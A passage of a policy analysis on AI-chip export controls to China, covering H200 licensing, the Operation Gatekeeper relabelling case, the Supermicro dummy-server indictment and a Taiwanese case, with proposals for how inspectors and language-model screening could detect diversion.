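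Exporters must certify all this, though they cannot observe much of it. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expected that exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply" would get licences. BIS estimated that the rule would bring 100 more applications and 28.3 more hours of paperwork a year. That is 17 minutes per application, which is little time to describe a buyer's screening procedures, let alone check whether the buyer follows them.

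Some of the worst problems reported so far could be discovered without any knowledge of chips. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*, a New York Times investigation, describes visits to two Chinese companies that BIS had approved to handle H200s, apparently to assemble them into servers for other customers. The registered office of one, New Matrix, was unfinished, with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the property managers had no record of the company. The other, Maginfra, had a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. Corporate records connected New Matrix's owners to a private equity firm on a US trade blacklist. Analysts believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a blacklisted server maker.

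An empty office would be a good reason to hold a licence until someone had seen the company's workshop, though it would not prove diversion, since a young company might do its assembly elsewhere. A general inspector with the address could have raised this concern. Laboratory tests might not have revealed it, because every chip sent to these companies could have passed.

### Approvals and shipments by late 2026

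In November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports that 879,868 had been approved by 11 May, across 21 applications. The BIS tables mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

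Deliveries came later and were much smaller. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Nvidia's H200 sales to China totalled $2.4 billion in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips, though the actual price may have differed. By late November, Nvidia had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

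The laboratories' names do not appear to be public. Exporters have to give them to BIS, but press accounts of the committee's records name only the buyers. It is also unclear how many chips the laboratories tested or whether any failed. The workload may not have been heavy, since 59 tests for each of nine batches of 10,000 chips would come to 531 tests.

Critics have objected mostly to the buyers and paid little attention to the tests. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former US official Chris McGuire calls it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. The timing weakens his point somewhat. Business Today notes that Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list, but Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not formally on it when BIS approved their licences. Those three companies were to receive 122,000 of the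 272,000 chips in question.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. BIS has defended its licensing by pointing to the extra national-security requirements in the January rule.

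The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. According to a committee summary of the lawyer's testimony, Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and others, and relayed the companies' edits to US agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The same article cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. A clerk could have checked the buyer's name against the blacklist, if the paperwork named the university.

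## Relabelled GPUs and the tools for recognising them

Until January 2026 BIS expected to refuse applications to sell H100s or H200s to China, and some traders exported them without applying. On 8 December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, its investigation of one network of these traders. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that, on the same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The network's export papers described the chips as "adapters" or "computer servers", and workers had covered Nvidia's name on many boards with stickers reading "SANDKYAN".

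Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, has pleaded guilty. Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan deny the charges against them. The details below about Gong and Yuan are allegations from sworn statements by BIS agents.

### The purchases in Texas

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but the company was inactive until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The company then agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, or about $22,900 per chip, according to court documents cited in Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The Wire China identifies the supplier as Lenovo, which says the customer falsified its identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

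The first order was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight GPUs and goes inside a server. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, though the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He travelled to North Carolina to inspect the goods, then sent shipping papers that listed them as "Computer Servers". This description was close to the truth, so an officer who opened a box might well have accepted it. The goods left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 and went on to Hong Kong.

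In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 more baseboards, and named a Thai AI company as the user. BIS agents stopped the first batch in Atlanta on 24 February. It had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China, Trump’s DOJ*, but it is unclear whether the agents noticed this before or after they stopped the shipment.

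Covering Katy News reports that the Atlanta shipment contained 32 chips, while The Wire China reports 32 baseboards, which would hold 256 chips. The second figure fits the order better, since Lenovo was selling baseboards. A customs officer could also confuse baseboards with chips if a packing list says "32 units".

The sums reported in the case are easy to confuse because they count different things.

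| Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $160.8 million | Chips that Hao Global agreed to buy |
| $53 million | What it paid the supplier |
| More than $50 million | Wire transfers it received to fund the purchases |
| About $50 million | Technology that reached China, according to investigators |
| About $100 million | Further exports that investigators say they prevented |
| $30.3 million | Boards and servers that BIS detained in New Jersey |

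The $100 million is presumably mostly chips that Hsu had ordered but not paid for. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* puts the operation's seizures at more than $50 million in GPUs, though another version of the department's announcement includes cash in that total.

### The relabelling in New Jersey

The network allegedly used warehouses around New York to disguise chips before export. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), the BIS affidavit against Gong, describes a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired the workers and told them where to go. On 29 April 2025, another member of the chat asked for the measurements of a GPU so that two labels would cover its barcode and the Nvidia trademark. That evening someone reported finishing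 60 units. O'Neill takes these to be baseboards, which would mean as many as 480 GPUs.

An undercover agent visited one of the warehouses on 12 May and watched two men stick SANDKYAN labels over Nvidia's product codes. One of the men told him the relabelling was for "export purposes". The next day, agents found that the boxes had new stickers describing the contents as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan, and fresh tape over the anti-tampering tape. They moved everything to a government-controlled warehouse.

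*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the BIS affidavit against Yuan, states that the owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered him $1 million to return them, but wanted them inspected first. Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly arranged for six people to inspect them, at least four of them his own employees. On 27 May they opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory, and an associate then wired the money. Three lorries came for the goods the next morning, but BIS agents arrived and detained them.

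Hsu and Hao Global had pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026, and he agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence. Gong faces up to ten years if convicted of conspiring to smuggle, and Yuan up to 20 if convicted of conspiring to violate export-control law. By 1 March 2026 both had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston.

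### What exposed the scheme

The affidavits don't explain how the investigation began. Agents were already looking into the network when, on or about 10 May 2025, they received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in the New Jersey warehouse. The same day they interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse. He told them that 14 pallets were there and another 26 were on the way, and gave them photographs of opened Nvidia boxes. The Wire China says it is unclear who tipped off the agents. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told the publication that somebody had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". He supports a bill in Congress that would reward people who report such schemes.

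Investigators also learned of a second shipment from a person, an employee of Yuan's company who had agreed to help them. On 28 May the employee told them that Nvidia GPUs were being stored in the company's Virginia office. Agents followed the goods to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports, where the pallet now carried labels saying "Contactor controllers", parts for electrical switches. The invoice listed the goods as "PCIE Modules", a general term for plug-in computer parts. BIS opened all 26 boxes on 10 June and found 85 A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, worth about $663,000.

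Export records helped confirm the scheme. In May, agents searched the government's database for a New York shipping company that handled goods from the first warehouse. Since 12 March, the company had been declaring exports of "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards" to an air freight facility near Toronto airport. It stated in the filings that no licence was required and left the export-control classification number blank. Agents visited the listed exporter's Colorado address and found a shared office where nobody had heard of the exporter.

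By then the filings went back two months. An analyst could have found them in March, but would first have needed a reason to look at this company. Adapters are ordinary goods, and presumably many honest exporters leave the classification number blank when they think their product is uncontrolled. The filings looked much more suspicious once an informant had pointed to the warehouse.

### Warning signs and the expertise they require

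Most of the warning signs in these cases required no knowledge of chips.

| Sign | Expertise needed | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A company inactive for ten years orders $160 million of hardware | None | A new business using an old company |
| Its office is vacant, or nobody at the address knows it | None | The staff work elsewhere |
| A deposit arrives from Hong Kong and goes to the supplier two days later | None, with bank records | An agent buying for a customer |
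| Nothing about the brand appears online | None | A small manufacturer |
| New tape covers the anti-tampering tape | None, on site | A warehouse repacked the goods |
| Labels and invoice describe the goods differently | None | A careless clerk |
| An "adapter" has eight large processor modules on it | A reference picture | Few |
| A board has lost its labels, and its exact model is unknown | Specialist | Replacement or repair |

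US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei, whose office is prosecuting the case, said Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Lenovo or a bank could have asked how such a company intended to pay. A customs officer at the airport would have had much less information, since bank transfers do not appear on export papers.

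The smugglers seem to have worried about checks of this kind. After BIS detained the boards, one of Yuan's alleged associates circulated a document about how to explain them. It described a second Colorado company as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, and suggested building a simple website for it. Yuan allegedly warned that if his company posed as the customer, some documents would have the wrong dates. An auditor could catch wrong dates without technical training. But a website is cheap to build, and a network with more time could have given its shell companies a more convincing history.

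Altered labels prevented BIS from identifying some of the Nvidia baseboards detained in New Jersey. BIS identified 91 H200 baseboards and 20 A100 baseboards, but listed another 23 only as Nvidia baseboards of unknown part and model. It also could not classify 14 boxes of H200s without knowing their specifications.

BIS held the goods despite this uncertainty. At the time, A100, H100 and H200 baseboards all required a licence for China, so an officer only needed to recognise the general type. The import tariff requires officers to identify the exact model, because it covers the H200 module but not the H100. A specialist might have to power up an unlabelled board and read its identity electronically.

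### Training, reference pictures and remote specialists

Customs services already train officers to recognise controlled goods they could not classify themselves. The US Department of Energy's nuclear-security agency has supported commodity-identification training for customs officers in other countries. It covers goods useful in weapons programmes, such as special steels, carbon fibre, vacuum pumps and pressure gauges. Officers learn what these goods look like, how sellers pack them and which industries buy them. They need only recognise when to hold a shipment and call someone who can determine the exact control number.

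Recognising an AI accelerator should be easier to teach than recognising special steel, which looks much like other steel. A baseboard has eight large modules in a regular pattern, and stickers do not change its shape. O'Neill notes that the packaging of a relabelled board appeared identical to Nvidia's own. A reference card could show the boards and GPU cards from several angles, with their labels visible and covered, next to a real adapter for comparison.

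The six inspectors sent to check the boards on the smugglers' behalf carried something similar. Their instructions had photographs of Nvidia labels and of baseboards with SANDKYAN labels, and the inspectors used these to check every box in a day. They probably had an advantage over customs officers, because most of them worked for a company that services data centres. One of the men who stuck on the labels had less relevant experience, but he told agents that he had seen videos about Nvidia products that could not go to China and suspected he was handling them. However, he had seen the boards while they still had Nvidia's name on them.

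Port officers who detect radiation have long been able to consult remote specialists, which lets a few specialists support many ports. A lorry or container passes through a portal that measures its radiation. If the reading is high, an officer uses a handheld instrument to identify the likely radioactive substance. Many alarms come from harmless goods such as ceramics or fertiliser. If the result is still unclear, the officer can send the data to scientists, who advise whether to release the cargo.

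The last two steps would work for chips. An officer could open a box, photograph the board and its connectors, record its weight and send the photographs and weight to an engineer on call. The engineer might recognise a baseboard in minutes, and could ask for another picture if a sticker covered something important. Customs would need to agree in advance how long it could hold a shipment while waiting for the engineer's answer.

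No equivalent of the portal exists for GPUs, because a boxed GPU is switched off and emits no signal that would identify it. An X-ray could show a dense board with eight modules, but customs would still have to choose which boxes to scan, based mostly on export papers that the smugglers wrote.

### Language models as classification aids

In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, IAPS tested whether a language model could classify goods for export control. IAPS gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a small set of questions and one tool for looking up federal regulations. The paper reports qualitative patterns and gives no error rate.

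The model identified an Nvidia Vera Rubin accelerator board from an image alone. It also recognised a controlled chipmaking machine from its name and model number, even though the researcher had mistyped the number. In other answers, it combined the list of controlled goods with definitions from a different part of the regulations and accurately converted units.

Some of the questions may have been too easy. One description gave figures that matched the thresholds in a particular entry on the control list, which was a strong hint, and the model's answer included this match. Real applications come with data sheets and letters containing a lot of irrelevant information. IAPS recommends testing several models with such material and with unusual products, because BIS has already classified the common ones many times. BIS would hardly need a model to classify the H200, for example, from its full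 part number.

The model recognised one board from one image, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would recognise smuggled accelerators. An officer's picture might show half a board in bad light, with another company's name on it. A useful test would include relabelled accelerators, ordinary circuit boards that resemble them, and pictures taken by officers in warehouses. It would measure how often the model missed an accelerator and how often it mistook something else for one.

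Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, tested how accurately AI models assign tariff codes to products from US customs rulings. GPT-5 gave the correct ten-digit code in about 25% of cases. A smaller model they had trained on earlier rulings was right in 40%, and it got the first six digits right in 57.5%. The six-digit figure is more relevant to the semiconductor tariff, whose three provisions are six digits long. Importers often ask for rulings when the classification is doubtful, so the models may do better on everyday goods, and newer models may do better on both. Even so, an importer who relied on an answer with a 40% chance of being right would regularly pay the wrong duty.

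### Does human review save any labour?

IAPS argues that no errors are acceptable in export classification, so a human must review the answers of any model that makes them. It says that verifying a classification takes as much effort as making one, so using a model that needs review saves no labour. The model becomes useful only once it is at least as reliable as a human licensing officer.

The claim about equal effort seems too strong, and IAPS does not support it with timings. If a model proposes a control number and cites the relevant paragraph and the line on the data sheet, a reviewer can check the chip's performance against the threshold much faster than they could find that paragraph among hundreds. Human officers also make mistakes, so a standard of zero errors would rule them out too. Even if a model saved no time, it could be useful as a second opinion, because an officer could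 recheck the cases where they and the model disagreed.

IAPS's argument is stronger when the reviewer must exclude every other entry on the list, as with the goods detained in New Jersey. Fox lists A100 baseboards under entry 4A090, which covers certain high-performance computers and their parts, but puts the detained servers containing such boards under 5A002, an entry mainly for encryption equipment. A reviewer told "4A090" for a server could confirm that its chips exceeded the performance threshold and still miss the better entry. To find it, they would have to think of encryption, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save them.

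Choosing which boxes to open differs from classifying products because an officer can act on the model's answer without reviewing it first, then check it by opening the box. A false alarm takes some of the officer's time and delays the exporter, whereas a wrong classification can let a controlled product leave without a licence or stop one that needs none.

A made-up example shows how inaccurate such a model can be and still help. Suppose exporters file 10,000 shipments of "adapters", of which ten contain GPUs, and officers have time to open 100. If they choose at random, they can expect to find 0.1 of the GPU shipments, so most of the time they will find none. Now suppose a model flags 80% of the shipments with GPUs and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags

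0.80 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 208 shipments,

of which eight contain GPUs. Officers who open 100 of the 208 can expect to find about four. The improvement over choosing at random is

share of GPU shipments flagged ÷ share of all shipments flagged = 0.80 ÷ 0.0208 ≈ 38.

About 96% of the flags are false, so the model would be useless for classifying goods, but it is quite good for choosing which boxes to inspect. Even a worse model, which flagged half of the GPU shipments and 5% of the harmless ones, would find GPUs about ten times as often per inspection as choosing boxes at random.

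The model would save officers labour only if it worked from records they already had. In the New Jersey case, it could have compared the description with the shipper's address, the blank control number and the exporter's lack of a trading history. The declared value might also have helped, since Hsu paid about $180,000 for each of his first baseboards, a very high price for an adapter. But the affidavits do not say what values the exporters declared, and a smuggler can understate the value.

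The model in the example still misses two of the ten GPU shipments, and smugglers would try to learn which kinds it misses. Hsu's first shipment went out as "Computer Servers", which might have attracted less attention than a crate of very expensive adapters. Customs would therefore have to keep opening some boxes at random, including ones the model had not flagged, to catch new disguises and to find out how often the model was wrong.

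## Dummy servers shown to inspectors in Southeast Asia

Prosecutors allege that smugglers put real-looking labels on dummy servers so that inspectors would believe the real ones were still in Southeast Asia. The real servers came from Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. The case is larger than Operation Gatekeeper, in which a network allegedly mislabeled chips to get them out of the United States.

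A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. It charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so the details below remain allegations against those two.

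### The purchases

The buyer was a Southeast Asian company that the indictment calls "Company-1". *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release on the indictment from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how the servers reached China. Company-1 ordered servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

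Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the press release. The release does not state how much of that total reached China, though news reports often give the full amount as the value of the smuggled goods. It does state that at least about $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

The timing may reflect new US export restrictions, which Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reports were due to start on 13 May 2025. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Company-1 had brought in only $99.7 million of revenue in Supermicro's 2024 financial year, but was already the manufacturer's 11th-largest customer.

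Supermicro's compliance team evidently had doubts about this growth. It put holds on shipments and opened audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

### Three inspections

The first audit began in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, also a Supermicro employee, to carry it out. DIGITIMES reports that the purpose was to avoid scrutiny of the data centres that supposedly held the servers.

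Supermicro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Gerut reports that Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. Sun expected to need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance worker was allegedly elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. A CNN report carried by KION, a Californian broadcaster, adds that Sun provided photographs and videos of the staged servers. It describes the absent worker as "one of the compliance auditors", so a colleague may have visited the warehouses.

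Sun told Liaw that the audit had run smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" He was still placing orders days later.

Accounts differ on the number of replicas. The U.S. Attorney's Office refers to thousands, while Gerut writes of hundreds at the August audit. Sun's count fits the higher figure better, unless some of the units were genuine or some boxes were empty.

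In December 2025, BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, an end-use check on goods already shipped from the United States. Before the visit, Sun and a broker had allegedly unpacked some of the August replicas. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the replicas, then put the replicas back into Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. When the officer came, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

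It is unclear why the replicas needed different stickers. BIS may have asked about different servers than Supermicro asked about in August, in which case the numbers on the old stickers would not have matched BIS's list.

### Evidence that fitted both accounts

An inspector who looked only at the outside of the goods would have seen much the same thing whether the real servers were in the warehouse or in China.

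| Observation | If the servers were there | If prosecutors are right |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro boxes on the floor | Company-1 had not installed the servers yet | The boxes held replicas |
| Labels and serial numbers that match the order | Supermicro attached them at the factory | Sun and the broker attached them with a hair dryer |
| Photographs and videos | They showed real servers | They showed replicas, and Sun supplied them |
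| 2,107 units | Company-1 had stored 2,107 servers | The staging crew had set out enough replicas |
| Papers naming Company-1 as the user | Company-1 was the user | The defendants and Company-1's executives wrote false papers |

The same people controlled all five, so together they were worth little more than one. The photographs could have been authentic, with the correct date and place, and still have shown replicas.

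The auditor could have made the count more useful by comparing it with Supermicro's sales. At $300,000 to $400,000 per server, which is a rough assumption, $2.5 billion would buy about 6,300 to 8,300 servers, and 2,107 units would be only a quarter to a third of the total. Some servers may not have arrived by August, and the audit may have covered only certain orders. But even without opening any boxes, an auditor with the delivery records could have asked where the other servers were.

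### Did the December inspection succeed?

Fortune (2026) reported in May that prosecutors accused Liaw of "successfully fooling inspectors" with a warehouse of fake servers. The prosecutors' own wording is more cautious. The U.S. Attorney's Office describes the December staging as "an attempt to pass an inspection". A senior official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's parallel press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, says the dummies were there "to mislead inspectors", without confirming that the deception worked. Fortune's "inspectors" could also refer to Supermicro's auditors.

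Prosecutors say the visit did take place. The Indian Express reports the allegation that Sun made false statements to the Commerce Department officer during the inspection. None of these accounts includes the officer's conclusion. The officer may have believed "Michael", left with doubts, or arrived already suspecting fraud.

The grand jury returned its indictment about three months later, and by then prosecutors had the camera footage. That speed suggests investigators were already interested in Company-1, though they could have obtained the footage after the visit. The evidence therefore supports an attempt to deceive BIS but doesn't show whether it worked.

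The August audit is a clearer success for the smugglers, since orders continued. But the replicas may not be why it succeeded, because an auditor who accepts entertainment from the company under audit might have approved the servers without seeing any replicas.

### Simple tests of a boxed server

Several cheap additions to the inspection could have helped an inspector who was in the warehouse. The two press releases do not describe the inside of the replicas, so some of the results below depend on how thoroughly the makers copied the interior of the real servers.

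An inspector without technical skill could have insisted on choosing the boxes at random. Random selection alone would not have exposed the replicas, because every box had a plausible label. The inspector would also have needed to put the chosen box through a test that a replica would fail. If all the boxes held replicas, testing one would have been enough. If only some did, the sampling formula used for laboratory tests would give the number to draw.

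To open the chosen unit, the inspector needs a screwdriver, a reference photograph and someone who can lift the cover without damaging the machine. Company-1's technician could lift it while the inspector watched. The inspector would look for the baseboard and its eight modules, each under a metal heat sink. An empty case would have exposed the scheme at once. Replicas with imitation boards and heat sinks might have fooled a general inspector, and a specialist might then have had to remove a heat sink to check the chip. But the smugglers would have had to build convincing interiors for every box an inspector might choose, which would have cost far more than stickers.

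Weighing is easier still. The inspector needs only a pallet scale, and not even a data sheet if the air waybill shows what the box weighed when it left the factory. A real eight-chip server can weigh about 130 kilograms, and a hollow copy would probably weigh much less. However, ballast could make up the difference. If each replica were 50 kilograms too light, correcting all 2,107 would take about 105 tonnes of steel or sand, which a crew with forklifts could handle at a trivial cost compared with the value of the servers. Weighing would have caught replicas without enough ballast, and opening a few boxes of the correct weight would have exposed the ballast in the others.

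Switching a unit on is the test that most clearly suits this case, because the replicas allegedly did not work. It is also the hardest to arrange, since an eight-chip server can draw about as much power as three or four electric kettles and a warehouse may not have the right sockets. The host could use this as an excuse to refuse the test, so the inspector should be able to have the chosen unit moved somewhere with suitable power. A non-specialist can see whether the unit starts, but a cheap computer hidden in the case could also spin the fans and light the screen. A technician should therefore start the server from the inspector's own USB drive and have it list the accelerators inside. A trained inspector could do the same with written instructions.

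Honest servers sometimes fail to start, for instance because a part came loose in transit. Suppose this happens to 5% of them. One dead server would then be weak evidence of fraud, but the chance that three randomly chosen honest servers all fail is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. Faulty wiring in the warehouse could stop all three, so the technician should first plug a machine known to work into the same socket.

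The inspector could use the same list of accelerators to match internal serial numbers to external ones. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can report their serial numbers to software, and a server manufacturer can record which chips it put in which machine. The inspector would need that record before the visit, preferably from the factory rather than the sales staff, since two of the defendants worked in sales and business development. Comparing the numbers is clerical work. Moving a sticker with a hair dryer does not change the number stored in a chip, and a replica without GPUs would have had no chip numbers to report. Printed labels inside the case would be weaker evidence, because the smugglers had access to the real servers and could have copied their labels before sending them to China. A determined forger could also make a computer display false numbers. Attestation, in which the chip itself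 produces a signed report, is meant to prevent this.

An unannounced visit requires legal authority but no technical knowledge. A manufacturer can write the right to visit into its sales contract. A US officer may need the host government's agreement, which makes a complete surprise harder. In August, the smugglers would have found it very difficult to organise a staging operation for about 100 people in an afternoon. By December they already had replicas, and an inspector who arrived without warning might have found them neatly boxed. Their serial numbers might have been wrong, however, because Sun and the broker allegedly changed the stickers before the inspection. A surprise visit would have worked best with a list of serial numbers that the host had not seen.

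An inspector could also have asked for the warehouse's recent camera footage. Anyone can recognise two people unpacking servers and using a hair dryer on the labels. The host could have refused or claimed that the system had deleted the recordings, but a refusal would have given the inspector a reason to open more boxes.

None of these tests would show what Company-1 intended to do with genuine servers, so an inspector would have to come back. Numbered tamper-evident seals on the boxes would make the second visit quicker. If Supermicro's auditor had sealed the August boxes and listed each seal number alongside the server's serial number, BIS could have asked for the list in December and looked for broken seals or boxes with new numbers.

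### Expertise, independence and procedure

Better technical training would not have fixed most of the alleged failures.

| Event | What allegedly went wrong | Type of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of late 2024 | Chang arranged for a friendly auditor | Independence | Somebody outside sales appoints the auditor |
| Holds on shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to remove them | Independence | Only the compliance team can lift a hold |
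| Audit of August 2025 | The auditor accepted entertainment and was not there | Independence and procedure | A ban on hospitality, and at least two auditors on site |
| Evidence from August 2025 | Sun supplied the pictures | Procedure | Auditors take their own pictures of units they choose |
| Inspection of December 2025 | The officer was shown replicas and met a man with a false name | Unclear | Identity checks, and tests of randomly chosen units |

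Supermicro had the expertise to check the servers, since it makes them. Any of its engineers would probably have recognised an empty replica with the cover off. But an engineer at the entertainment venue would have learned as little as an accountant there. An accountant who knew nothing about GPUs but insisted on seeing three servers opened might have ended the scheme in August.

The compliance team's holds and repeated audits suggest that it suspected something. In Fortune (2026), an outside commentator named Rybicki called the deception "a pretty sophisticated scheme" that the compliance function apparently did not detect, which is a little unfair. The team had difficulty because the people it needed to investigate included a board member and a manager who could influence the audit. The replicas were elaborate, but the first two audits were defeated by older methods, a sympathetic auditor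 and a free outing.

Gerut recounts that the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It set up an in-house export-control programme before the government formally brought charges. Two decades later, it employed people to ask about customers like Company-1, but its senior staff could allegedly still interfere with the answers.

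Expertise might have mattered most in the December inspection, because the BIS officer was in the warehouse in person and presumably had no stake in Supermicro's sales. The public accounts don't establish whether the officer opened any of the replicas. If the officer looked only at boxes and stickers, short instructions for opening and starting a server could have compensated for a lack of technical training. If the officer opened a replica and it looked convincing, the inspection needed a specialist.

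### The prosecutions as of December 2026

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He has been released on a $5 million bond. His trial was first set for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware, but *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported on 10 June that it had moved to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had told the court about a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro and argued that the company's response could produce documents important to the defence. Fortune (2026) also reported the postponement in August. Some October articles still gave the November date, apparently copied from earlier coverage.

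Sun had pleaded not guilty at the same hearing as Liaw, but changed his plea to guilty on 8 October under a deal with prosecutors. The Indian Express lists four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The last was not among the three charges announced in March. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes the general account of the scheme much more credible, but it does not prove Liaw's part in it.

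Chang was a fugitive when the court unsealed the indictment and had not appeared in court by October. He, Liaw and Sun each faced up to 20 years in prison on the export-control charge.

Supermicro announced in August that it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development after an internal investigation, and that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US-listed companies, has separately subpoenaed Supermicro for documents about customers, including Company-1. If Liaw's case goes to trial in March, the BIS officer could be called to testify about what "Michael" said in the warehouse and whether anyone opened a box.

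## Comparing a server order with the site meant to house it

A buyer who promises to run servers needs a site with enough power, racks and network capacity. An inspector can check for these before the supplier ships anything. In a Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that a company obtained 130 AI servers by declaring a site that could not have run them.

On 24 August 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office announced charges against nine people. Taipei Times (2026) reports that eight are charged with breach of trust and document forgery, and the ninth in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. The eight include one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two of Supermicro's. Prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached Chinese customers and that Taiwanese customs officials stopped the other 56. The Associated Press gives the same figures in PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan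 charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

Prosecutors cited in The Korea Times (2026) say that breaking the US chip restrictions is not itself a crime in Taiwan. Their case therefore rests on the alleged deception of Nvidia and Supermicro. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* notes that Taiwan has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, and Supermicro says it has not been accused either. The distributor's general manager has confessed, but the details below are the prosecutors' allegations.

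### The order and the declared site

The buyer, a Taiwanese server trader called Flying Tiger Technology, ordered machines built around the B300, an Nvidia accelerator newer and faster than the H200. Supermicro sells these machines only to companies on an Nvidia whitelist, and buyers must declare the end user and agree not to resell. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist by undisclosed means.

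*高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, describes the declaration. On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's general manager named the company as end user and Taiwan as the country of installation. He stated that the servers would not go to parties under US sanctions and gave their location as a rented machine room at Chief Telecom, a data-centre company.

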